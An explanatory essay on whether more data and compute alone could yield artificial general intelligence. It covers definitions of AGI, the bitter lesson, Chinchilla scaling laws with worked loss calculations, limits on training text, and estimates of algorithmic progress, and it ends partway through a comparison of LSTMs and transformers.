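# Whether more data and compute alone can lead to artificial general intelligence, and what technology S-curves say about it

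## The question and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a person. Nobody has yet built a system that everyone accepts as AGI. Over the past decade or so, developers have found that a language model (a program that learns to predict text) tends to get better when they make it larger, train it on more data and use more computing power, or compute, to train it. Researchers disagree about how far this improvement can go. The question is whether AI would reach general intelligence if data and compute grew but methods stayed the same.

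Whether more data and compute alone can lead to artificial general intelligence is a counterfactual question. Developers rarely change only one thing between one model and the next, so there are few clean cases among released systems where only data and compute increased, and most of the evidence is indirect.

Whether more data and compute alone can lead to AGI is often confused with whether AI will keep improving. AI could improve for decades and stop short of AGI, or reach it by a method that nobody has thought of yet, and neither outcome would settle what more data and compute alone can do. The phrase "scaling hypothesis" adds to the confusion because writers use it for claims of very different strength. The version in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* is that "GPT-like AIs get better with scale" (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models). Someone can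 believe that and still think the improvement will end well below human level.

Another substitute question is whether the companies' whole programme will succeed, meaning scale plus whatever new methods their researchers find. In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) gave a 70% chance of AGI by 2040 from scaling, algorithmic progress and hardware advances combined. The essay is written as a debate, in which the believer projects the benefit of multiplying compute by a hundred million but counts better algorithms as part of that increase. This is reasonable for predicting when AGI will arrive, but 70% is only an upper limit on Patel's probability for scale alone, and he does not say how much lower that probability is.

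People who think more data and compute alone can't lead to artificial general intelligence may still expect a great deal from AI. Before he left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by ..." (large language models). He has since started a company to build an alternative, according to Transformer's 2026 article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

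### Three claims about forecasts

One argument against forecasting AGI from the growth of data and compute has three parts. First, more data and compute do not guarantee the best result, because the method itself may be poor. Second, a method should be judged by what it could become after further work, rather than by whether it already beats the state of the art (the best result so far on a given test). Third, technologies tend to improve along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as they near a ceiling. A steep trend may therefore flatten, or a successor technology may take over.

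Even if all of this is true, scale alone could still lead to artificial general intelligence. The present method might not be the best available, and its curve might have a ceiling, but that ceiling could lie above the level at which people would call a system generally intelligent. Scaling would then be inefficient but sufficient. To conclude that scale alone is not enough, one needs a further premise, either that the ceiling lies below that level or that the world cannot supply enough data and compute to reach it. None of the three claims contains that premise, and much of the dispute is about it.

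### What grows and what stands still

Scaling means increasing the compute, the data or the size of the model while keeping the method fixed. Developers measure size in parameters, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly the parts of a model influence one another. The independent writer Gwern reports in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Gwern gives 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3, or roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day.

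Method is everything other than quantity: the architecture (how the parts of the model connect), the training objective (the measure of success used in training), the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the choice of data, and how the developer divides the compute. The dominant architecture is the transformer, which dates from 2017. Its characteristic operation, attention, lets the model use any earlier part of a text to predict what comes next.

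Current models use compute both during training and when they answer questions. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text or other data. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model attempts tasks and learns by trial and error, because the training procedure rewards good answers. Test-time compute is the compute the finished model uses while working on a problem, for instance to reason at length before it answers.

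The distinction between quantity and method is sometimes unintuitive. Doing ten times as much reinforcement learning is scaling, but adding it to a recipe that lacked it is a change of method. Training on more web text is also scaling, but filtering the text, or having a model write new training text, changes how the data is chosen and therefore the method. The condition that "methods stood still" must therefore specify a date. Scaling GPT-3's recipe produces a larger pure text predictor with no reinforcement learning stage, while scaling the 2026 recipe also increases reinforcement learning and test-time reasoning. Someone could consistently answer no for the older recipe and yes for the newer one, and two people who disagree about scaling may just have different recipes in mind.

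### Where the bar for AGI sits

AGI is the other loose term. Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997 for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). Current definitions differ in what they count and in whom they compare AI with. OpenAI's charter counts "most economically valuable work" (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND, 2026). Google defines AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), "humans" here could mean the best human at each task, an average one, or one picked at random.

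Definitions of AGI vary widely. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale called Levels of AGI in 2023. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises its lowest level as requiring only performance equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human's. At the other extreme, Sarma and colleagues list a definition that requires a system to match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Such differences move forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Differing definitions also prolong disputes when people agree on the facts. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), when a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, people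 largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as AGI.

Some researchers have tried to make AGI measurable. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper tests ten broad abilities, taken from a psychological theory based on a century of human ability tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, which is 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. Burnell and colleagues use a different list of ten faculties. They propose reporting a system's percentile on each within a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, but so far they have produced such profiles only for hypothetical systems.

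The choice of test can partly determine whether more data and compute alone seem enough for AGI. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information from experience. Developers normally freeze a model's parameters once training ends, and it is not obvious why making the frozen model larger would help. Anyone who counts continual learning as part of AGI therefore has a reason to doubt scale alone, but that reason is much weaker for someone who counts only economically valuable output. François Chollet's definition, one of several in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills given its prior knowledge and experience. Under this definition, a system earns less credit for a skill the more data it took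 to learn it.

Others reject the term. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, calls the question of scaling to AGI "probably ill-conceived", because he finds the concept of general intelligence meaningless. His objection applies more to the term than to the question, since one can still specify a list of tasks and a level of performance and ask whether a system would reach it with more data and compute but an unchanged method.

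### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

The best-known case for scale is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation are ultimately the most effective, "by a large margin". He attributes this to the falling price of compute. Researchers tend to work as if the compute available to them were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But within slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more compute becomes available, and the methods that can use it do better. Deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Search combined with learning from self-play had similar success in Go twenty years later.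 In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that contained hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later moved the field further away from such knowledge.

In every one of these cases a new method displaced an old one, so Sutton's argument does not imply that more data and compute alone are enough. He advises preferring search and learning because they keep improving as compute grows, but he does not claim that any existing method needs no further change. In his account of the losing side, built-in knowledge helps in the short term, progress then plateaus, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach, which resembles the S-curve argument.

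Gwern comes closer to answering yes. His "strong scaling hypothesis", which he described in 2020 in response to GPT-3, is that once researchers have found a scalable architecture, they can "simply train ever larger NNs" (neural networks), and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. He contrasts this with a weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind at the time. In that version, AGI needs the right algorithms, and researchers must find them piece by piece before each piece can scale.

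To explain why learning to predict text could teach a model so much, Gwern measures the model's error in bits per character. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Knowing how frequent each letter is lowers it to about 5, knowing spelling to 3 or 4, and knowing which words go together to somewhat under 3. At around 2, the sentences begin to make sense. People manage about 0.7. The improvements get smaller and harder as training goes on. For example, always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" lowers the error by less than 0.02 bits per character compared with guessing. Gwern argues that the remaining gap between models and people consists of all the mistakes that take causal reasoning, common sense or an understanding of other minds to avoid, so a model that closed the gap would have to have acquired these abilities.

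He acknowledged that even if a perfect predictor would have to be intelligent, training might never produce one. Training one might take more text than exists, or abstraction might require a different architecture, in which case current models would "saturate at poor performance" whatever one did. GPT-3 persuaded him because its error kept falling as OpenAI had forecast from earlier, smaller models. But he said he did not know which new abilities a further drop in error would bring, and knew of nobody who did.

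The opposing text is *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning. He was replying to Nando de Freitas, an executive at DeepMind, who had announced on Twitter in May 2022 that AI was now "all about scale" and the game was over. Marcus argued that success on some problems with one strategy does not guarantee success on all of them. He called Sutton "only half right", judging his claim nearly correct about the past but dubious about the future. He called de Freitas's position "scaling-über-alles", though the usual name became "scaling maximalism". Marcus conceded that his label was not entirely fair. De Freitas's list of remaining work included smarter memory, greater compute efficiency and innovative data, all of which are changes of method, so even he was defending something closer to the whole programme than to scale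 alone. In a later essay, *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus described his target more exactly, defining pure scaling as "just adding more data and compute to extant LLM architectures".

Later in 2022, Marcus described three ways scaling maximalism might fail. First, data might run out. He cited a new mathematical proof for this, but warned that it made too many assumptions to be treated as certain. Second, compute might run out. He and his coauthors estimated in an unfinished manuscript that mastering one broad benchmark by scale would take over a quarter of the electricity the United States used in a year. Third, performance on some important tasks might not improve with scale. His example was a test of implied meaning by Laura Ruis and colleagues, in which a model has to recognize that "I wore gloves" means no in answer to "Did you leave fingerprints?" Size made little difference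 for most models, and the best scored 80.6%.

A shortage of data or electricity would halt scaling before anyone learned what the method could do with more. If larger models did no better on some task, that would be direct evidence that the method itself has a limit. The implied-meaning test provided this more relevant kind of evidence, but it was a single test of one year's models, and a best score of 80.6% does not show where the limit lies.

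All these texts are now dated. GPT-3 was striking in 2020 because it could pick up a small task from a few examples. Sarma and colleagues report that in December 2025 the testing organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours. Models released in 2026 have gone further.

### Three curves called "S-curve"

Gwern ended the summary of his essay by asking whether the 2020s would bring "sigmoid or singularity". A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, but the term "S-curve" is ambiguous because people use it for graphs with different axes.

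One kind of graph plots a technology's performance against research effort, such as money, compute or years of work. Its inflection point is where each extra unit of effort starts to bring less improvement than the one before. Another kind plots performance against calendar time. Textbooks often merge the two. The horizontal axis in The Open University's *Innovation and the S-curve*, for example, shows effort, which "could be time, resource investment or similar". But the two curves have different shapes unless effort grows at a steady pace. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds ten points to a test score. Starting from 1 unit of compute, the first ten points take 9 more units, the next ten take 90, and the next ten take 900, so the curve of score against compute flattens from the start. If the developer multiplies compute by ten every two years, the score rises in a straight line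 over time. If the budget then stops growing, the line goes flat, although nothing about the technology has changed.

Performance can rise in a straight line over time even when returns to effort are diminishing steeply, and a flat line does not necessarily mean that the method has reached its ceiling. Plotting performance against effort comes closer to the question here, as long as effort means data and compute. Research effort usually also includes funding for people who change the method, so the curve for a whole field can keep rising while the curve for each method flattens. Gwern reprints a 2014 drawing that divides natural language processing into successive curves of this kind.

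The remaining graph shows how a product spreads among buyers. If most people adopt it around some average date, with a few much earlier and a few much later, the running total of buyers forms an S-curve whatever happens to the product's performance. The telephone could have spread through a country without getting any better. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, which shows strong demand but isn't evidence about whether larger models will reach AGI. Only the two graphs of performance, against effort and against time, are relevant to that question.

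## Theory: what the scaling formulas promise

For one measure of performance, researchers have a formula for the curve of performance against effort. The measure is loss, a language model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Gwern's bits per character measure the same thing in different units. A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from model size, data and compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind they trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted the losses with this equation:

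L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the measured losses. E is the loss that would remain if N and D were unlimited. The multipliers A and B set the size of the other two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast those terms shrink as N and D grow. The formula includes compute, C, indirectly through N and D. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND.

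Each term stands for a different source of error. E is the unpredictability of text itself. Even an ideal predictor can't reliably predict how a stranger will finish the sentence "My favourite colour is". A/N^a is the error from limited model size, which makes a model fall short of the ideal predictor even with perfect training. B/D^b is the error from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The last two terms together are the reducible loss.

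The constants in the original paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, and found that the formula with its original constants fitted them poorly. One of the lead authors of the original paper then explained that the fitting program had averaged errors where it should have summed them, and so had stopped too early. The corrected law is:

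L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The formula describes transformers that DeepMind trained in 2022 on its own collection of text. The constants differ for other models and data, so the figures that follow are illustrations, not forecasts for current systems.

### A worked example

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.0815 and the data term is 0.0752, so the reducible loss is 0.157 and the total loss is 1.974. At that loss, the model's uncertainty is on average about the same as in a choice among 7.2 equally likely tokens. If the reducible loss were zero, the number would be 6.2.

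Now multiply the compute by ten and split the increase evenly, so that parameters and tokens each grow by a factor of about 3.16. The reducible loss falls to 0.104, a cut of about a third. Further tenfold increases each remove about a third of what is left:

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
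| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 1,000× | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 |

Returns to compute diminish from the beginning of this curve, with no slow start or inflection point, so it isn't S-shaped. Improvements become very small but never stop.

Nobody has observed the floor. It is an extrapolation, and its value depends on the fit. With the original constants it is 1.69, which would leave the same model a reducible loss of 0.227 instead of 0.157. The form of the equation is also open to revision. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula and reports that it extrapolates with smaller errors than Hoffmann's in most of its tests.

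### Gopher and Chinchilla

The first of the three claims about forecasts, that more data and compute do not guarantee the best result, is true even under this formula. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Most of the large models that followed trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the problem to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Kaplan's team had measured losses partway through runs whose learning-rate schedules suited longer runs. Those losses were too high, which made training on less data look worse than it was and contributed to the conclusion that size should grow faster than data.

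DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, was one of these models. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by using about the same compute to train Chinchilla, the model in the worked example, which has a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. The corrected formula gives a reducible loss of 0.182 for Gopher and 0.157 for Chinchilla. The data term contributes 0.132 of Gopher's 0.182. A model trained on 300 billion tokens would need about 2.2 trillion parameters to match Chinchilla, which is nearly eight times Gopher's size and compute.

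Chinchilla did better on almost every test, but the comparison is imperfect. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer and split text into tokens slightly differently, and DeepMind had only these two comparable runs at that scale.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it costs less to run. The best ratio for larger budgets is also uncertain. For runs of 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that any ratio from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their fit.

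### Where a better method enters the formula

A change of method can also alter the constants. If a developer always uses the best split, the formula simplifies to a reducible loss of K/C^g, where K combines the two multipliers and the exponent g is about 0.18 in the corrected fit. Rounding g to 1/6 makes the arithmetic easier.

A method that lowers K by 10% reaches any given loss with 47% less compute, because 0.9^6 is about 0.53. The percentage saved is the same for small and large models.

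The advantage of a better exponent grows with scale. With an exponent of 1/6, halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute, and cutting it to a tenth takes a million times. With an exponent of 1/5, the same reductions take 32 times and 100,000 times. If two methods with these exponents start with the same reducible loss at the same compute, the one with the better exponent needs half as much compute for the first reduction and a tenth as much for the second. A method with a good exponent but a poor multiplier can therefore perform worse in every small-scale comparison and still perform better at large scale. This is the mathematical case for the second claim about forecasts, that one should judge a method by what it could become.

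Researchers disagree about whether they can change the exponent at all. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness and colleagues studied several fields, including language, and found that better architectures and optimizers shifted the whole curve but did not change its steepness. Liu and Gore propose an explanation in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), which they call a hypothesis that still needs verification. They trace the data exponent to softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. They trace the size exponent to two general features of large networks. Their internal representations hold more concepts than they have dimensions, and successive layers do similar work, so adding layers mostly averages out errors. This puts both exponents at 1/3, close to the corrected fit. Since the best split makes N and D each grow as the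 square root of compute, each term then falls as compute to the power −1/6. On this view, new architectures mostly change the multipliers.

Other evidence, however, suggests that model design and the choice of optimizer can change the exponent. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found that models which gain layers partway through training have a better exponent than standard transformers. For one of their variants, the advantage disappeared when they reused the standard transformer's training settings, which may be why earlier studies found no such advantage. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, measured exponents of 0.31 and 0.12 for two optimizers on the same problem. They used a simplified mathematical model and leave open whether the difference carries over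 to large language models. Chen and colleagues fitted their laws to runs of up to 10^20 operations, while large training runs now use 10^25 or more. If it persists across that range, even a small difference in exponent would have a large effect.

For a given body of text and a given amount of context, the floor is a property of the text, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) proves that a better architecture can't lower it. Changing what the model reads or predicts can. More context never makes the next token less predictable on average, and often makes it more predictable. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought his experiments on English suggested that this benefit levels off after about 100 characters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, 2025) repeated the measurement with language models and found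 that many kinds of text kept becoming more predictable as the context grew to at least 10,000 characters.

A lower limit on loss doesn't necessarily limit a model's intelligence. Gwern argues that a model would have to be intelligent to reach that limit. But some tasks may demand more certainty than their data allows. According to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), neither scaling nor extra context will help with such tasks, and the only remedy is to redefine them.

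### Running out of text

The formula assumes that every token is new, but there may not be enough new tokens. The original paper estimates that a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the high-quality text on the public internet at about 10 trillion tokens and notes that training sets are already approaching that amount. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that this supply would run out between 2026 and 2032 (summarised in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025)).

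Under the corrected formula, a model of 500 billion parameters that read all 10 trillion tokens once would have a reducible loss of about 0.078, half of Chinchilla's. Making the model larger without more text would help less and less, because the data term would stay at 0.037 however many parameters the model had. A shortage of text therefore sets a second floor, above the irreducible loss. The distance between the two floors depends on the formula's constants, which come from 2022.

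Developers can train a model on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a scaling law in 2023 in which a repeated token counts for less than a new one. According to *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), their work and later studies suggest that the benefit of extra passes soon levels off, and that with too many passes the model overfits, learning the particular texts at the expense of patterns that apply to new ones. Liu and Gore are more optimistic. They argue that loss falls with the number of training steps, and that new text matters mainly because training normally uses it at every step. Once a dataset is large and varied enough, they think more steps on old text might be enough to keep lowering loss. This is an inference from their theory that they have not tested on repeated data, so the measurements of repetition should carry more weight for now.

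Choosing training data more carefully might also help. Under a power law, each additional example teaches the model less than the one before, because the model has already learned much of what it contains. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022) shows that, in theory, ranking examples by usefulness and keeping only the best could make error fall exponentially with the number kept, far faster than under any power law. Its image recognition experiments did beat the power law, though this depends on having a good ranking. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score each example separately fail when they keep less than about 30% of the data, which is where the largest gains should be. Because selection needs a larger pool to select from, it saves compute more reliably than it relieves a shortage of text.

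Developers can also train models on data other than human text. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that video could supply 10^15 to 10^16 tokens, a hundred to a thousand times the text supply, but a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph, and developers would need new techniques for models to learn from it. In mathematics and programming, models can write their own training data, because a computer can check the answers.

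Simply repeating the text is the only one of these remedies that doesn't change the method, so it is the only one that counts as scaling alone if text runs out before AGI arrives.

### Loss is not ability

Nobody knows what loss corresponds to AGI. The formula's predicted losses for Gopher and Chinchilla differ by 0.026, a little over 1% of the total. Yet on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a collection of reasoning and language tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects (college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic) and tied with it in two others. Some of these exceptions may be noise, but the same lower loss brought large gains on some tasks and none on others.

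A small fall in loss can reflect a large gain in one ability, because loss is an average over every token and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. Gwern's example of "he" and "she" illustrates this. Tasks with many steps amplify small improvements further. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a chain of twenty steps 12% of the time, compared with 36% at 95% per step and 82% at 99%. But a model can also lower its loss without getting better at logic, by learning rare names or the formatting of web pages.

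Critics of scaling point out that scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next word, but users care about what it can do, and no law predicts which new abilities will appear at the next scale. New abilities have appeared so far, but that may not continue. If models can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training data, more data will stop helping once it no longer adds new tasks.

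Researchers can sometimes forecast test scores as well as loss. Chen and colleagues used small runs to predict how a model trained with eight times the compute of the largest run they fitted would score on CORE, a combined benchmark. They predicted 0.384 and measured 0.387. But this was a single run, at about the level of a mid-sized GPT-3, on tasks that smaller models could already partly do, so it doesn't show that anyone can forecast an ability that small models show no sign of.

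The critics are right that the scaling formulas don't show that scale will produce AGI. But the lack of a law linking scale to new abilities only justifies uncertainty, and confidence that scale alone will fail needs a further argument. One such argument is that models can't go much beyond their training data, if that is true. The formulas can't be used to test this claim, because they describe how well models predict text similar to their training data.

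### What steady gains cost

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that steady gains take exponentially rising amounts of compute. The worked example supports this. In the corrected fit, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute, and cutting it to a quarter takes about 2,400 times. Each successive tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less, first by 0.053, then by 0.035, then by 0.023.

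The usual reply is that compute has been growing exponentially too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, multiplies three yearly growth factors: about 1.5 for the compute a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is a little over 11, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". At that rate, the reducible loss in the worked example would fall by about a third every year.

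However, the factor of 3 comes from better methods. If methods stopped improving, growth would be 3.75 times a year, and a tenfold increase would take about 21 months. If spending also stopped growing, leaving only cheaper hardware, the same increase would take nearly six years. For scale alone, the reply therefore depends mostly on how long companies can keep raising their spending, which no scaling law covers.

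Ability might also rise faster than loss falls, as it did between Gopher and Chinchilla. Genewein and colleagues think that exponential growth in effective compute could make ability grow linearly, exponentially, or anywhere in between. Ord's point is therefore about when further scaling becomes unaffordable, and it doesn't limit what a model could do if someone paid for that scaling. The point also applies here only to pre-training, since the formula doesn't describe the returns on compute spent on reinforcement learning.

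### Unlimited compute

If compute were unlimited, no clever method would be necessary, and there are proofs of this that don't involve neural networks. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a procedure, now known as Levin search, for any problem whose solutions a computer can check. It runs all possible programs side by side, giving each n-bit program a share of the running time proportional to 2^−n. It checks each answer the programs produce and stops at the first correct one. If an n-bit program solves the problem in t steps, Levin search will solve it in roughly 2^n × t steps, even if nobody knows in advance what that program is.

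AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends the idea from solving problems to acting in the world. It is a mathematical definition of an agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its observations so far. An environment generated by an n-bit program gets a weight of 2^−n, so simpler explanations count for more. The agent takes the action with the highest expected reward across these environments. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, treat this kind of "Universal AI" as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence. No computer can run AIXI exactly. A version that considers only programs of up to n bits and runs each for t steps needs on the order of 2^n × t steps per decision.

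So one fixed method would reach general intelligence through more compute alone, given enough of it. But the factor 2^n makes the result useless at any affordable budget. For a program of only 100 bits, about 13 characters of text, the factor is about 10^30, or four million times the number of operations used to train GPT-3. For 1,000 bits it is about 10^301, and a program for general intelligence would presumably be much longer than that. The proofs also don't apply to transformers, which do not search through all programs. At realistic budgets, the choice of method makes an enormous difference. If a designer can work out ten bits of the program in advance, Levin search needs about a thousand times less compute to find the rest.

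## Controlled experiments: equal compute, different methods

Researchers can test whether a better method only shifts the loss curve or also makes it steeper. They train models with different methods and compare how much compute each method needs to reach the same loss. Most published comparisons use models far smaller than commercial ones, because each comparison takes several training runs.

### Compute-equivalent gain

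The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method takes 6 × 10^20 operations to reach a certain loss and the new one takes 2 × 10^20, the gain is 3.

One number can describe the gain from a change of method only if the gain is the same at every scale. For the previous section's two methods, with scaling exponents of 1/6 and 1/5, the gain is 2 at half the starting reducible loss and 10 at a tenth of it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute. A change of method is scale-invariant if its gain stays constant as compute grows, and scale-dependent if it doesn't.

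The gain can also be undefined, because the old method may stop improving before it reaches the new method's loss, no matter how much compute it uses. A finite gain, however large, means only that the old method needs more compute to reach that loss.

### Estimates from the historical record

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measures how much less compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. To match it, a network had to include the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the photographs in a standard collection. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and each pass took half as much compute. Over the same period, better hardware lowered the price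 of compute by a factor of 11. The figure of 44 is sensitive to details of AlexNet's training run. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been a factor of 30.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) relied mostly on published results. Ho and colleagues collected the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula in which a parameter or a token counts for more the later the model appeared. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The version published at the NeurIPS conference gives a wider interval, from 2 to 22 months at 90% confidence.

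If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, the gain compounds to about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, though later papers often quote the figure for 2012 to 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years, and Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement to that growth. They call the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation because no two models in their data showed a gain that large.

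The estimate also has a statistical problem, which Whitfill (2025) describes in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The fit attributes a lower loss partly to the resources a developer used and partly to the year. But developers choose their resources after seeing how good their methods are. If a company with excellent methods can win with a modest dataset, it has less reason to collect a huge one. Dataset size then looks less useful than it is, and the fit attributes too much of the improvement to the passing of time. The data exponent is one sign of this bias, at about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues and about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed. As a first pass, Whitfill concludes that the fit overstates the rate of progress about ninefold.

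The factor of nine applies to the yearly rate, which compounds, so if it held for the whole estimate, the total gain would fall from 22,000 to about 3. That is hard to believe, and Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The bias could also run the other way if the companies with the best methods have the largest datasets. In his simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on which of these patterns he assumed. Because the error could be large in either direction, we can't tell from the historical record how much methods contributed. Whitfill recommends experiments that set compute and method independently.

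Ho and colleagues describe an experiment from another part of computing, a 2020 "time leap challenge" for SAT solvers, which are programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The experimenters ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so twenty years of better methods had helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

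### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues ran a similar experiment on language models. They started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered version could reach. That loss corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 200 equally likely tokens.

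| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer's main operation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer optimizer (AdamW in place of plain gradient descent) | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions in place of the original encoding | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, the simple non-linear step inside each layer | 1.17 |
| A different learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

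All these gains are below 2, and they shrink further when combined. Developers often assume that separate gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption with a "Retro Transformer", in which they reversed four changes made since 2017. If the gains multiplied, the modern version would need 3.55 times less compute, but the measured gain was 1.33. When they compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before transformers, the predicted gain was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

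Their explanation is that the parts of a design depend on one another. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so someone who swapped in one old part at a time would overestimate how much each newer part had improved the car. Published claims that one change doubles efficiency may be too high for the same reason if the test removes a component from a system that its developers tuned to include it.

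Gundlach and colleagues reach a total gain of only about 76-fold on small models, even with generous allowances from other studies for changes they did not test. The historical estimate of 22,000-fold is about 290 times larger. Either that estimate is badly wrong, or some methods help much more at large scale than at small scale.

### LSTMs against transformers

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary of the earlier tokens, while a transformer can access those tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. They tuned the learning rate separately for each type of model and fitted a power law to the reducible loss.

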